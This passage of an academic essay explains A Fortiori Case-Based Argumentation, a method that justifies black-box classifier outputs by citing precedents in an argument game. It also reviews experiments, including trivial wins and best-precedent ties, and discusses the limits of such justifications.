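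The second task was to say whether a given difference could be played up or played down. A lawyer can play down a missing factor by pointing to another one that supports the same intermediate concern. The five models designed to reason at length scored between 65% and 92%, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The third task was to find all the differences that could be played up but not played down, and the same models scored between 11% and 34%. These scores give no credit for partly correct answers, since an answer counted only if the whole set was correct. The ordinary program that produced the answer key, however, got every problem right by applying the rules. Zhang and colleagues give designers a good reason to leave this analysis to such a program and use language models to read the text.

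The program still needs somebody to draw up the hierarchy, and each precedent has to include decisions about the intermediate factors. A patient teacher can supply these, though the robot will have to ask her several questions where it used to ask one. They are harder to get from labelled data. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij, 2023) develops another hierarchical version of the theory, partly with the explanation of classifiers in mind. There too, low-level factors lead through intermediate concepts to an outcome, and earlier decisions about those concepts constrain later ones. But a bank normally records whether an applicant got the loan, not whether the loan officer considered her income stable or her debts manageable. Unless somebody adds those judgements afterwards, a method that works from the records alone has to compare applicants feature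 by feature, with one fixed direction for each feature.

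## Justifying a classifier's output by citing precedents

A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation (AF-CBA) is one such method. It cites a past case to support a single classifier output, then goes through every objection an opponent could raise. Prakken and Ratsma developed the method in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) extend it and use its present name in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*.

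### What the method needs

AF-CBA needs the labelled training data, a direction for every feature, the focus case and the classifier's output for that case. The classifier must have exactly two possible outcomes. An expert can supply the directions, or a program can compute them from correlations. The method does not need access to the classifier itself, so it works the same way for a neural network, a simple formula or a vendor's secret software.

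AF-CBA takes a classifier's decision as an input and looks for a defence of it, whereas a program like HYPO takes an undecided dispute and generates arguments for both sides. Whether the classifier granted or refused a loan, AF-CBA would argue for that decision. Without access to the classifier, nobody can tell how it reached its output, but one can still ask whether the past cases support that output, and on what assumptions. Peters and colleagues therefore call the result a justification, a word they reserve for explanations produced without looking inside the model.

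The training data may also be unavailable, because the vendor keeps it secret or because it has disappeared since the classifier was built. Peters, who works for the Netherlands National Police and Utrecht University, and his co-authors have seen privacy rules keep employees from viewing the data even though they could use the classifier. They suggest building the case base from the classifier's own earlier outputs. The precedents then record what the classifier learned, even where that differs from what it was supposed to learn. Peters and his co-authors see this as an advantage because it ties the justification more closely to the classifier. But one mistaken refusal can then be cited to justify another, and they admit that it is hard to say which kind of case base is better.

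### Relevant differences and the best precedent

Since labels come without stated reasons, AF-CBA uses the result model. Take a precedent c with facts X that was decided for s, and a focus case with facts Y. The *relevant differences* between them are

D(c, Y) = (X(s) \ Y(s)) ∪ (Y(t) \ X(t)),

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. In words, these are the factors for s that the focus case has lost and the factors for t that it has gained.

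Prakken and Ratsma define a relevant difference in two clauses. If the precedent and the focus case have the same outcome, a difference is relevant when it makes the focus case weaker for that outcome. If they have opposite outcomes, a difference is relevant when it makes the focus case stronger for its own predicted outcome. The two clauses give the same formula, because anything that strengthens the case for one side weakens it for the other. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), Peters, Bex and Prakken use a single definition for both situations, by which a difference is relevant if the focus case is weaker in that respect than the precedent for the precedent's outcome.

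Suppose a classifier has predicted that the plaintiff wins F1, the open trade secrets dispute with the bribed employee. The relevant differences with c1, which the plaintiff won, are that F1 involves no deception and that its information could be reverse engineered. The information was also obtainable elsewhere in c1 but not in F1, but this difference is not relevant because it only helps the plaintiff. The relevant differences with c2, which the defendant won, are that F1 involves security measures and that its information was not obtainable elsewhere.

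A precedent forces its outcome exactly when it has no relevant differences with the focus case, because it passes the result model's quick test when D, the set of those differences, is empty.

The proponent of the output opens with a *best precedent*, a precedent with the predicted outcome whose relevant differences from the focus case are minimal. This means that no other precedent with that outcome has only some of the same differences. The following trade secrets example adapts an abstract one by Prakken and Ratsma. The focus case has deception and disclosure, and the classifier predicts a win for the plaintiff. The plaintiff won one precedent with deception, security measures and disclosure, and another with only deception and security measures. The first precedent differs from the focus case only on security measures. The second also differs on disclosure, so it is not a best precedent.

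A precedent is best if its differences from the focus case are minimal, meaning that no other precedent has only some of those differences. A precedent that differs on income alone and one that differs on age, debts and employment can both be best, because neither set of differences contains the other. There are often several best precedents, and the basic method does not choose between them. Peters and colleagues also take each precedent's authoritativeness into account, but this either leaves the number of best precedents unchanged or raises it.

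The precedent must also be *citable*, meaning it shares with the focus case at least one factor favouring the precedent's outcome. A prediction can fail even this weak requirement. If the classifier predicted a win for the plaintiff on the facts of c2, the proponent could not cite c1, because the only factor for the plaintiff in c2 is the bribery and c1 involved no bribery. With no other precedent available, the method could not defend the prediction.

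### Abstract argumentation and the grounded game

The debate relies on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An *abstract argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and the attacks between them. The theory uses only these attacks, not the content of the arguments, to determine which arguments a reasonable person could accept. The *grounded extension* is one cautious selection of such arguments. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) explains that one constructs it by starting with all the arguments that nothing attacks. One then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, by attacking each of its attackers, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, neither is accepted.

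A game between two players can check whether a particular argument belongs to the grounded extension. The proponent puts the argument forward, and the players then take turns attacking each other's last argument. The proponent may only use arguments that the opponent's last argument does not attack in return. A player who cannot move loses. The argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan with a successful reply to every move the opponent could make.

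In AF-CBA, the arguments are precedents and claims about precedents. The user receives a winning strategy for the proponent as the justification. This strategy is a tree with the cited precedent at the top, all possible objections below it and a reply under each objection.

### The moves

The opponent can object to the cited precedent in three ways:

- The focus case lacks factors that helped the winner in the precedent.
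- The focus case has new factors against the predicted outcome.
- There is a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome.

The two objections about differences are the standard ways to distinguish a case. The proponent can *downplay* such a difference by substitution or by cancellation.

| Objection | Reply by substitution | Reply by cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable factor is missing | A similar favourable factor has taken its place | An unfavourable factor is missing too, which makes up for it |
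| An unfavourable factor is new | It only takes the place of a similar unfavourable factor in the precedent | A favourable factor is new too, which makes up for it |

The proponent can also substitute for some of the factors in an objection and cancel the rest. CATO already had versions of two of these replies, replacing a missing favourable factor with another favourable one and cancelling a new unfavourable factor with a new favourable one. Prakken and Ratsma added the other two.

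In the conference talk *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, Prakken (2025) gives an example about a company that wants to know which customers will leave. The proponent argues that John will stay because, like Maria, he recently visited the company's website. The opponent objects that Maria also downloaded software, while John did not, and that John ignored the last mailing. The proponent replies that John also showed interest in the products, by downloading a brochure, and that contacting the help desk makes up for ignoring the mailing because it shows he is still in touch.

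Counterexamples need a different kind of reply. The proponent cannot just cite the original precedent again, because the reply must attack the counterexample without being attacked back, and precedents with opposite outcomes normally attack each other. The exception is a precedent with no relevant differences from the case being classified, which a precedent with such differences cannot attack. So if the proponent's precedent forces the predicted outcome, the opponent can cite only counterexamples that force the opposite outcome.

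When the proponent's precedent has relevant differences with the focus case, the proponent answers a counterexample with a reply called *transformed*. Each downplaying reply also specifies an edit to the cited precedent. Substitution swaps one factor for another, and cancellation adds or removes a pair of factors. Once the proponent has dealt with all the differences, the edited precedent has no relevant differences with the focus case, and the counterexample is no longer a reason to doubt it. The proponent may transform only the precedent they cited to open the game.

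HYPO's debates were more symmetrical than AF-CBA's. Prakken recounts that the plaintiff in HYPO answers the defendant's counterexamples by distinguishing them in turn. The proponent in AF-CBA instead relies on having repaired the original citation.

### F1 argued to the end

The classifier predicts that the plaintiff wins F1, and the proponent cites c1, the only precedent in which the plaintiff won. The opponent can object in three ways, so the game has three branches.

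1. *There was no deception in F1.* The proponent replies that there was bribery instead. Both are questionable ways of getting hold of a secret.
2. *The product in F1 could be reverse-engineered.* The proponent replies that the information in c1 was obtainable elsewhere, which is much the same. In both disputes, the defendant could have learned the secret without the plaintiff.
3. *The defendant won c2.* The proponent replies that c1 can be transformed into a precedent that matches F1.

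The opponent cannot attack any of these replies, so the proponent wins all three branches. The table shows what the replies do to c1.

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 as decided | deceived, measures | obtainable, disclosed | plaintiff wins |
| Bribery replaces deception | bribed, measures | obtainable, disclosed | plaintiff wins |
| Reverse engineering replaces availability elsewhere | bribed, measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | plaintiff wins |

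The last row contains exactly the facts of F1. If a court had decided the case in that row, the decision would force a ruling for the plaintiff in F1. No court has decided it, so the precedent exists only if one accepts the two substitutions.

The grounded extension gives the same result without a game. Nothing attacks the proponent's three replies, so they enter the extension in the first step. Together they attack every objection to c1, so c1 enters in the next step.

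The proponent could instead have used cancellation, arguing that the missing deception matters less because the information was not obtainable elsewhere, and that the bribery makes up for the reverse engineering. This edit removes deception and availability elsewhere from c1, then adds bribery and reverse engineering, which again gives F1. Both defences produce the same imaginary precedent, but accepting them requires different concessions. Someone who thinks that bribing an employee is much less serious than deceiving the plaintiff could reject the substitution and still accept the cancellation.

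If the classifier had predicted a win for the defendant, the proponent would cite c2, and the opponent would object that the information in F1 was not obtainable elsewhere, that the plaintiff had taken security measures, and that the plaintiff won c1. As before, reverse engineering can substitute for availability elsewhere. But the security measures are also new, and reverse engineering is the only new factor favouring the defendant, so it must offset them as well, unless the proponent simply declares that they make no difference. This defence seems more strained, but it also succeeds under the rules of the game. The method does not compare the defences of the two outcomes because it only looks for one of them.

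The method of Čyras and colleagues starts from a default outcome, does not use directions for factors, and gives a shorter justification for F1. If the default is a win for the defendant, the justification for the plaintiff's win consists of F1 alone, with no precedent. If the default is a win for the plaintiff, the opponent cites c2 and the proponent answers with F1, because the information in F1 was not obtainable elsewhere. Prakken and Ratsma think their own justification better shows why the opposite outcome was not reached, because it deals with c2 and explains why the plaintiff's precedent should prevail. Their justification requires directions for the factors, which are not always available.

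### "Worse" and "compensates"

With dimensions, the game needs fewer moves. The opponent has one way to distinguish a precedent, called *worse*, which lists every dimension on which the focus case is less favourable to the predicted outcome than the precedent was. The proponent has one way to downplay this distinction, called *compensates*, in which the proponent names dimensions on which the focus case is more favourable and claims that they make up for the others. Counterexamples and the "transformed" reply are unchanged. A precedent can now be cited if the focus case is at least as favourable to the outcome as the precedent on at least one dimension.

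In the version of F1 with dimensions, the opponent objects to c1 on the grounds that there was no deception, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff only controlled access to the premises instead of restricting visitors' entry. The proponent can point to three improvements over c1: the defendant bribed an employee, the information was not obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff told 10 outsiders instead of 20.

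The proponent may cite any or all of these improvements, but citing fewer commits the proponent to a stronger claim. The method edits the precedent by replacing its values with those of the focus case on every dimension that either player has named. If the proponent names all three improvements, the edited precedent is F1 itself. If the proponent names only the bribery, the edited precedent is a dispute that the plaintiff won even though she had told 20 outsiders and the information was obtainable elsewhere. Defending F1 does not require such a strong claim. The grandmother likewise committed herself to more by citing only the promise.

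Prakken and Ratsma call this way of editing rather crude. In the factor version, the proponent must say why a difference does not matter, for example because bribery is similar to deception. With "compensates", the proponent claims only that the good points outweigh the bad ones. Prakken and Ratsma note that the more specific reasons can be put back beneath this claim if somebody supplies them.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

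Peters and colleagues illustrate the game with a telecommunications company that wants to predict which customers will *churn*, or switch to another provider. Receiving a gift, attending a recent event and logging in to the website favour staying, while an expensive subscription favours leaving.

| | Gift | At the event | Website logins | High-cost subscription | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
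| Alice | yes | yes | 3 | no | stayed |
| Bob | yes | no | 1 | yes | left |
| Charlie | no | yes | 3 | no | predicted to stay |

The proponent cites Alice, a customer known to have stayed, to justify the prediction that Charlie will stay. Alice differs from Charlie only in that she received a gift. This difference is relevant because gifts favour staying, so her case does not force the prediction. If Charlie were the one known to have stayed, his case would force the prediction that Alice stays too.

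One of the opponent's two objections is that Charlie is worse than Alice with respect to the gift. Charlie is not better than Alice on any dimension, so the proponent has nothing to compensate with. The rules still allow the proponent to reply with an empty set of compensating dimensions. This amounts to claiming that the difference is too small to change the outcome, which here means that Alice would have stayed without the gift.

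The opponent also objects by citing Bob, who left. Bob is not much like Charlie, who attended the event, logged in more often and has a cheaper subscription. The opponent can still cite him because Charlie received no gift, and in that respect is at least as likely to leave as Bob. The proponent replies by transforming Alice into a customer without a gift, who matches Charlie on all four dimensions and stayed. The opponent has no further moves.

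The diagram that Peters and colleagues print with this example shows a somewhat different game from the one above, which follows their table and the 2022 rules. The diagram treats website logins as a second difference between Alice and Charlie, although the table gives both customers three logins. It also uses the event to compensate, although both customers attended. The proponent in the diagram distinguishes Bob directly, as in HYPO, whereas the 2022 rules require "transformed".

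If Charlie had logged in five times, the proponent could give a better reply by arguing that two extra logins make up for the missing gift. A manager at the company could then consider whether that is plausible. With the original numbers, she can only consider whether the gift mattered at all, which is useful if the company is about to decide who gets the next gift.

### Why the proponent always wins

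Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent has a winning strategy for every best precedent if some citable precedent has the predicted outcome and every objection about differences has at least one permitted reply. They call a set of permitted replies *explanation-complete* if it contains a reply to every such objection. Allowing empty replies is enough to make the set explanation-complete.

The proof is short because the games are short. Prakken's 2020 workshop version of *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* points out that each branch of the winning strategy has exactly three moves when the precedents force neither outcome: the proponent cites a precedent, the opponent objects, and the proponent replies. The opponent has no move against a downplaying reply, so an objection about differences always fails. The proponent can also use these replies to edit the precedent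 until it has no relevant differences, which makes "transformed" available against every counterexample.

A win for the proponent therefore does not show that the output is correct or even plausible. What the user learns depends on which replies the proponent needed, and those depend on which outcomes the precedents force.

If the precedents force the predicted outcome and not the opposite one, the proponent cites a precedent without relevant differences and the game ends. In an example that Prakken and Ratsma take from a mushroom dataset, a classifier labels a mushroom poisonous, and the case base contains a poisonous mushroom that matches it on 17 of 21 features. On the other four, including cap shape and habitat, the new mushroom's values support "poisonous" at least as strongly as the old one's. The new mushroom has relevant differences with every edible mushroom in the data, so the opponent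 has no reply.

If the precedents force neither outcome, the proponent's replies turn the cited precedent into one that forces the output, as happened with c1. The replies therefore list what one must accept for the output to be forced. For example, Prakken and Ratsma describe a telecom customer whom a classifier expects to stay. He has been a customer for three months less than the woman in the cited precedent and has spent $21 less in total, and both differences make him more likely to leave. But he also pays $7 less per month, pays by automatic bank transfer instead of by cheque, shares the subscription with a partner and is a man. The output follows if these four differences compensate for the first two. A user who thinks sex should play no part can leave it out and ask whether the remaining three are enough.

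If the precedents force the opposite of the predicted outcome, the proponent still wins, but accepting the defence would make the case base inconsistent. Suppose another customer, Dana, received a gift, missed the event, never logged in and has an expensive subscription. She is at least as likely to leave as Bob on every dimension, so Bob's case forces the prediction that she leaves, but the classifier predicts that she will stay. The proponent can cite Alice, because both women received a gift. The opponent objects that Dana is worse than Alice on the other three dimensions. Since Dana is better on none, the proponent has to give an empty reply. The edited version of Alice is a customer who matches Dana on every dimension and stayed. Adding her to the case base would contradict Bob's case, because he left although he had slightly more reason to stay.

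Prakken and Ratsma admit that a justification like this is weak, but argue that the user at least learns from it that the output conflicts with the precedents. A display that showed Dana's justification as another successful defence, without pointing out the empty reply or that Bob had no relevant differences with her, would hide this conflict, which is the most important fact about the justification.

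Precedents that are already inconsistent can also force both outcomes. In data on applicants to a master's programme, Prakken and Ratsma find an applicant whom a classifier would admit. The programme had admitted someone who was no better than this applicant on any measure, and had rejected someone who scored higher on all six graded measures. None of the three had research experience. The proponent cites the admission, the opponent cites the rejection, and the proponent wins with a "transformed" reply that leaves the precedent unchanged. This win is a formality, and it would be more useful to tell the user that the past decisions contradict each other.

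### What supports the replies

The replies in the proofs are claims without supporting reasons. The trade secrets precedents don't show that bribery resembles deception, nor do the telecom data show that a bank transfer makes up for three months of membership. Prakken and Ratsma deliberately leave open which substitutions, cancellations and compensations to permit. They call their model "top-level" because others can add an account of the underlying reasons.

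For substitutions, Prakken and Ratsma suggest a factor hierarchy like CATO's. Bribery and deception can replace each other because both count towards the same intermediate factor, the use of questionable means. Cancellations call for a judgement about what matters more, which they propose basing on the values that a decision would promote. The claim that the bribery makes up for the reverse engineering could rest on a preference for honesty over economic competition. An opponent who puts competition first could then dispute that preference, whereas in the basic game the opponent cannot attack the claim. They also envisage users supplying such information during the debate, but leave open how realistic this is.

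A bank or a telecom company is unlikely to have a hierarchy of factors for its customers, so Peters and colleagues describe ways to obtain the missing judgements from data. They use SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's outputs. In the simpler of their two methods, one set of dimensions can compensate for another only if its total importance is more than three times as great. Their example is a classifier that labels violent incidents as terrorism, where more casualties suggest terrorism and sophisticated weapons suggest organised crime. The focus case has 3 casualties and simple weapons, and the precedent, an act of terrorism, had 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons. The proponent can argue that the simple weapons compensate for the lower number of casualties only if weapons are more than three times as important as casualties in a classifier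 trained on such incidents.

The other method looks for such rankings separately in different groups of cases, since a feature may matter a lot in one group and hardly at all in another. It is more complicated, but it could partly make up for the assumption that features act independently.

Both methods make the replies depend on a statistical model's behaviour. This is reasonable if the aim is to stay close to the classifier, but if the classifier gives too much weight to a feature, that error will help justify its output. A hierarchy written by experts would not have this problem.

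Peters and colleagues drop the empty reply when they use AF-CBA to make predictions instead of justifying them, so the proponent can lose. If no ranking allows Charlie's other features to compensate for the missing gift, the citation of Alice fails, and the method has to try another precedent or leave the prediction that he will stay unjustified.

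## What such a justification tells the user

A justification from AF-CBA shows only that the classifier's output fits past cases, given certain assumptions. A user could easily mistake it for an account of how the classifier reached that output. The justification's value depends on what the assumptions are and on whether justifying a wrong output would have required worse ones.

### How the output came about and whether it is reasonable

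A Dagstuhl working group whose members included Canavotto and Prakken distinguished three notions, according to the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues. An *explication* helps the user understand how the system behaves in general, an *explanation* gives the reason for a particular decision or its cause, and a *justification* comes only after the decision.

The group's example was a system that predicts whether a patient will be alive in five years. If it predicts that she will be alive, we can ask why the system made that prediction and why it is reasonable to believe it. We can compare the two answers to judge how far to trust the system. With a black box, we can't make this comparison because we can answer only the second question.

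AF-CBA is in this position, and Prakken and Ratsma state plainly that its answer can deviate completely from the way the classifier works.

The working group noted that explanations matter for detecting bias, but a justification can mislead users about it. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. AF-CBA finds an earlier applicant who earned more, owed less, lived in a better district and was still refused. The citation is accurate and supports the refusal, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the new applicant would have got the loan at another address.

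### A defence for every output

AF-CBA also produces defences for wrong outputs, since the proponent of the basic game always wins if there is a precedent to cite. Users therefore learn little about whether an output is correct from the fact that it has a defence.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related objection to explaining black boxes with a second model. She argues that the second model must be worse than the first, since otherwise it could replace the first, and so it may distract users from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no predictions of its own that could compete with the classifier's. This answers Rudin, but it makes the first problem more pressing, because users never see a disagreement between the method and the classifier that could alert them to an error.

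Their answer to the first problem is that users can criticise the assumptions the defence needs. A loan officer might learn that a refusal follows from an earlier one only if two fewer years at the current address outweigh a much higher income. If she thinks they don't, she has a specific ground for criticising the output, which she would not have had from "refuse" alone.

This is a good reply, but it works only if defences of wrong outputs usually look worse than defences of right ones, and only if there are assumptions to examine. Prakken and Ratsma's experiments give some evidence on both points.

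### Trivial wins

They used three public datasets: edible or poisonous mushrooms, telecom customers who stayed or left (Churn), and applicants to a master's programme (Admission). They used each case in turn as the focus case, with its true outcome as the prediction and all the others as possible precedents. For the two larger datasets, they also ran the test on 500 randomly selected cases.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
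|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Trivial wins, 500 cases | 77.00% | 62.20% | 92.00% |
| Trivial wins, full size | 99.83% | 91.52% | 92.00% |
| Average number of best precedents, full size | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same, leaving out trivial wins | 9 | 19 | 6 |

In a *trivial win*, the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the focus case, so the opponent cannot distinguish it. Trivial wins become more common as the case base grows, because a larger case base is more likely to contain a precedent that received the same outcome and was no stronger for it than the focus case.

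This counts against the method because a trivial win gives the user no assumptions to examine. It does mean that a precedent forces the output, which is the strongest support a precedent can give. But Prakken and Ratsma want their explanations to be contrastive, meaning that they also show why the classifier did not choose the other outcome, and a game that ends after one move does not show this. They suggest showing the user some cases with the opposite outcome even after a trivial win, along with their relevant differences.

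The other problem is that precedents can force both outcomes. Prakken and Ratsma considered what happens if every case gets the opposite of its true outcome. The share of trivial wins then equals the share of inconsistent cases, which in the full datasets is about 1% for mushrooms, 20% for applicants and 52% for telecom customers. So a trivial win is strong evidence that a mushroom's label is right, but much weaker evidence for a telecom customer's. This evidence adds little for mushrooms, though, since several ordinary classifiers already reach 100% accuracy on that data.

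Flipping every outcome is also an easy test, because real classifiers tend to make mistakes on customers who resemble those with the other outcome, and these customers are likely to have a misleading precedent. Prakken and Ratsma therefore also used the predictions of actual classifiers, a logistic regression for Churn and a random forest for Admission.

| Share of trivial wins | Churn, 500 cases | Churn, full size | Admission |
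|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75.55% | 96.88% | 95.09% |
| Incorrect predictions | 59.34% | 93.51% | 68.75% |

On the full Churn data, the user learns almost nothing from a trivial win about whether the classifier is right. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, which is near its measured performance, it is right about 81% of the time when the win is trivial and 66% when it is not. For Admission, with a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the corresponding figures are 96% and 75%, although these are based on a few dozen errors at most.

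The absence of a trivial win is therefore more informative than its presence, and a designer could use it as a warning. But on the full Churn data, the warning would appear for only about 4% of customers and would miss more than 90% of the classifier's mistakes. Telling users when the precedents force both outcomes for a customer may help more, since the logistic regression scored 0.72 out of 1 on such customers and 0.89 on the rest.

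Across the three sets of 500 cases, 344 cases had no trivial win. More encouragingly, in all but one of these the proponent could defend at least one best precedent without an empty reply, meaning one that just declares the differences unimportant. But the proponent was defending true outcomes, and the rules accepted any improvement, however slight, as compensation. This result needs to be compared with how often wrong outputs need empty replies, which Prakken and Ratsma do not report.

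### Choosing among eighty precedents

Another problem is that many precedents can tie for best. If 80 are equally good, the choice of which one to show the user is somewhat arbitrary. Another might have required an assumption that she would reject at once, and a company that wanted its outputs to look reasonable could pick the most flattering one.

The averages slightly overstate this. Most of the 80 or so precedents belong to trivial wins, where they all support the output without any assumptions, so it matters less which one the user sees. In the remaining cases the averages are 9, 19 and 6, but the user may have to accept a different trade-off with each precedent.

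Van Woerkom and colleagues found that part of the problem came from the definition. Suppose a classifier rates a man of 40 with two prior offences as high risk, and two high-risk precedents are a man of 50 with three priors and a man of 20 with four. The first precedent's only relevant difference from the focus case is that he has more priors. The second has even more priors and is also younger, so he is a worse match on both counts. Both still qualify as best precedents because the original definition includes the precedent's value in each difference. "Three priors" and "four priors" are therefore different entries, so neither list of differences contains the other.

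Their replacement selects the precedents with relevant differences on the fewest features, then keeps those that match the focus case exactly on the most features. On the same three datasets, this reduced the average number of best precedents to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. The choice is less arbitrary in that fewer candidates remain, but counting features treats all differences as equally serious, so a precedent with one very large gap in income ranks above one with two tiny gaps elsewhere. In his doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom (2025) still calls the new definition somewhat ad hoc.

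### The classifier's own outputs as precedents

Peters and colleagues also tested the variant that needs no training data, in which the precedents carry the classifier's earlier outputs instead of the true labels used so far. They split the Churn data at random into two halves of 3,516 customers each and trained a classifier on one half. They then fed it the customers from the other half one by one and added each customer to the case base with the predicted outcome. They ran the experiment three times and averaged the results. The classifier's average accuracy was 0.77.

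By the end, the case base came close to the figures for one with true labels, in which about 2,435 of the 3,516 customers had trivial wins and the average number of best precedents was about 20. It also contained fewer contradictions than the case base with true labels. Peters and colleagues suggest that the classifier had misclassified the exceptional customers who caused contradictions under their true labels, which made those customers fit in with the others.

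They conclude that the variant has no serious adverse effects on their measures. However, the measures count wins, precedents and contradictions, and none of them depends on whether the precedents are correct. More mistakes can even make a case base more consistent. At an accuracy of 0.77, roughly 800 of the 3,516 precedents have the wrong outcome.

The choice between the classifier's own past outputs and true labels as precedents matters most when the classifier is wrong. For example, it might have mistakenly learned that customers who pay by cheque are about to leave, and so predict that a contented customer will go. If the precedents are its own past outputs, the proponent can cite dozens of customers who paid by cheque and were predicted to leave, and the defence looks solid. If the precedents have true labels, many of those customers stayed, so the opponent has counterexamples and the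 proponent may need a strained reply.

Peters and colleagues point out that annotators make mistakes too, so "true" labels can be wrong, and they insist that users must know whether the case base contains these labels or the classifier's own past outputs. Which one to use probably depends on what the user wants to find out. A customer who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether it was right, and the classifier's past outputs are poor evidence of that. An auditor may instead want to know whether the classifier treats similar people alike, and for this its past outputs are the right evidence. Where some true labels are available, it would be useful to run the game on both case bases and look at the outputs that are easy to defend with one and hard to defend with the other, such as the output for the customer who pays by cheque.

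### Reasons behind the replies

Better precedents don't help much if the proponent may claim that any strength compensates for any weakness. Van Woerkom and colleagues formalize the role of these replies with a *justification relation* between precedents and new cases. A precedent justifies an output if it forces that output, or if the features on which the new case is stronger than the precedent compensate for those on which it is weaker. They prove that the proponent can win with a precedent exactly when it justifies the output.

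The result shows that the game itself contributes little. Apart from the choice of precedent, the justification depends only on which compensations the designers allow. Prakken and Ratsma allowed all of them in their experiments, so every best precedent justified the output, and the game added nothing to the citation.

It is difficult to say which compensations are acceptable. Suppose a man of 45 with four priors was rated high risk, and the new case is a man of 50 with five. The extra prior may well make up for his being five years older. But in the original model, a compensation depends only on the new case's values, so accepting this one means accepting it even if the man in the precedent was 20. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore let compensation depend on both cases in full.

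They also list properties that designers might want. Under one of these, if one set of strengths makes up for one weakness and another set makes up for a second weakness, the two sets together make up for both. This can be a problem because the two sets can be the same. A high income that could make up for either a short employment record or large debts would then make up for both at once.

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2024), in *Arguments Based on Domain Rules in Prediction Justifications*, let experts supply the reasons. In their example, a classifier has labelled a violent incident as terrorism. The incident caused 10 casualties, and the attackers used a sophisticated weapon, which points away from terrorism. The cited precedent was an act of terrorism with 5 casualties and a simple weapon. The proponent wants to say that the higher number of casualties compensates for the weapon, and now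 needs a rule that supports this:

1. More casualties compensate for a more sophisticated weapon if there were at least 4 casualties.
2. As an exception, they do not if the weapon was extremely sophisticated.
3. The exception does not apply if there were at least 30 casualties.

The incident has enough casualties for the first rule. If the weapon was sophisticated but not extremely so, the reply stands. If it was extremely sophisticated, the reply fails, because 10 casualties are too few for the third rule. The user can see these arguments in a second diagram beneath the main one.

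Rules can also depend on time and place. For example, a pattern typical of Belfast in 1969 may count only there and then. Rules can also support an empty reply by including an expert's reason why certain differences do not matter in such a case. Experts can attack each other's rules, for example with a statistical analysis that contradicts another expert's professional experience.

This gives users much more to agree or disagree with. It would help most if designers also removed the unsupported empty reply, because the proponent could then lose, which would make a win informative. But the 2024 paper presents the method without an experiment and keeps the empty reply as a default to guarantee a justification.

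Adding an expert's rules to a justification is also in tension with a warning from van Woerkom and colleagues that a justification runs a high risk of becoming a rationalisation if its ingredients do not reflect the classifier's real reasons. An expert's rule about casualties and weapons may be excellent, but the classifier may not have learned anything like it. If it hasn't, adding the rule makes the justification more persuasive without making it a more accurate account of how the classifier works. That is acceptable if the user wants to know whether the output is reasonable, but dangerous if she thinks the justification shows how the classifier produced it.

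### Classifiers that reason from cases themselves

When the stakes are high, Rudin recommends building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. A classifier that reasons from cases would be one such model, and the debate it shows the user would be the reasoning that produced the output.

The approach of Čyras, Francesca Toni and their colleagues, which uses a default outcome and exceptions, can work this way. Suppose a bank grants loans by default. It has refused an applicant with missed payments, and granted a loan to an applicant with missed payments and a guarantor. A new applicant with missed payments then gets a loan if she has a guarantor, and is otherwise refused. Whether she gets the loan or not, the chain of cases that determines the decision also explains it.

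Toni and her colleagues used this approach on the mushroom data, after a neural network had reduced the number of features. Prakken and Ratsma report that it did better than a neural network and a decision tree, but also note that several classifiers are perfect on those data. The *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) is about how a program might learn which earlier cases are relevant to a new one. In 2026, Peters, Bex and Prakken turned AF-CBA itself into a classifier, using a version without empty replies.

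A system for the Dutch police comes closest to everyday use. Peters and colleagues describe a program, built by Daphne Odekerken and Bex, that compares a web shop with labelled precedents and classifies it as fraudulent, honest or neither. It then shows a human analyst the result and the decisive precedent. If the analyst disagrees, she can add factors to the case and correct the label, which improves the case base. Unlike AF-CBA, which has to justify whatever the classifier outputs, this program can leave a web shop undecided when the precedents don't settle the matter, much as the robot childminder would call a parent.

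A classifier that reasons from cases can still be wrong. If the bank should never have refused the applicant with missed payments, every refusal that relies on her case will be wrong too. But the user can see which case led to the error, and correcting it changes later decisions, whereas correcting a precedent in AF-CBA changes only the defence.

The theorem by Liu and colleagues suggests a way to learn something similar about a black box. It links consistent case bases to classifiers that respect the directions of all the features, and any such classifier that reproduces the precedents must also give every forced outcome. So if a black box contradicts a forced outcome, it either gets the precedent that forces it wrong or reverses the direction of some feature.

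The user can find out which by running the classifier on the precedent. For example, the classifier predicted that Dana, the telecom customer, would stay, but Bob's case forces the prediction that she will leave. The two differ only in that Bob logged in to the website once and Dana never did. If the classifier predicts that Bob will stay, it is wrong about a customer in its training data. If it predicts that he will leave, it has counted a login as a sign of leaving. Either way, without inspecting the classifier's internals, the user learns something about it that the argument game alone would not have revealed.

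### Evidence from users

None of these papers tests AF-CBA on the people it is meant to help. Prakken and Ratsma said in 2022 that the method's added value was not self-evident. Peters and colleagues wrote a year later that a thorough test would require a usability study, and the 2024 paper on domain rules still lists such studies as future work.

Van Woerkom cites proponents of case-based explanations, who say that people find them natural because they are simple, resemble everyday reasoning by analogy and draw on real evidence. But Prakken and Ratsma mention a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which suggests that people may see a decision as less just when it is explained with cases than when it is explained in other ways. They add that this could be because people understand case-based explanations better. If so, a lower rating would count in the method's favour, and asking users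 whether they like a justification would be a poor way to evaluate it.

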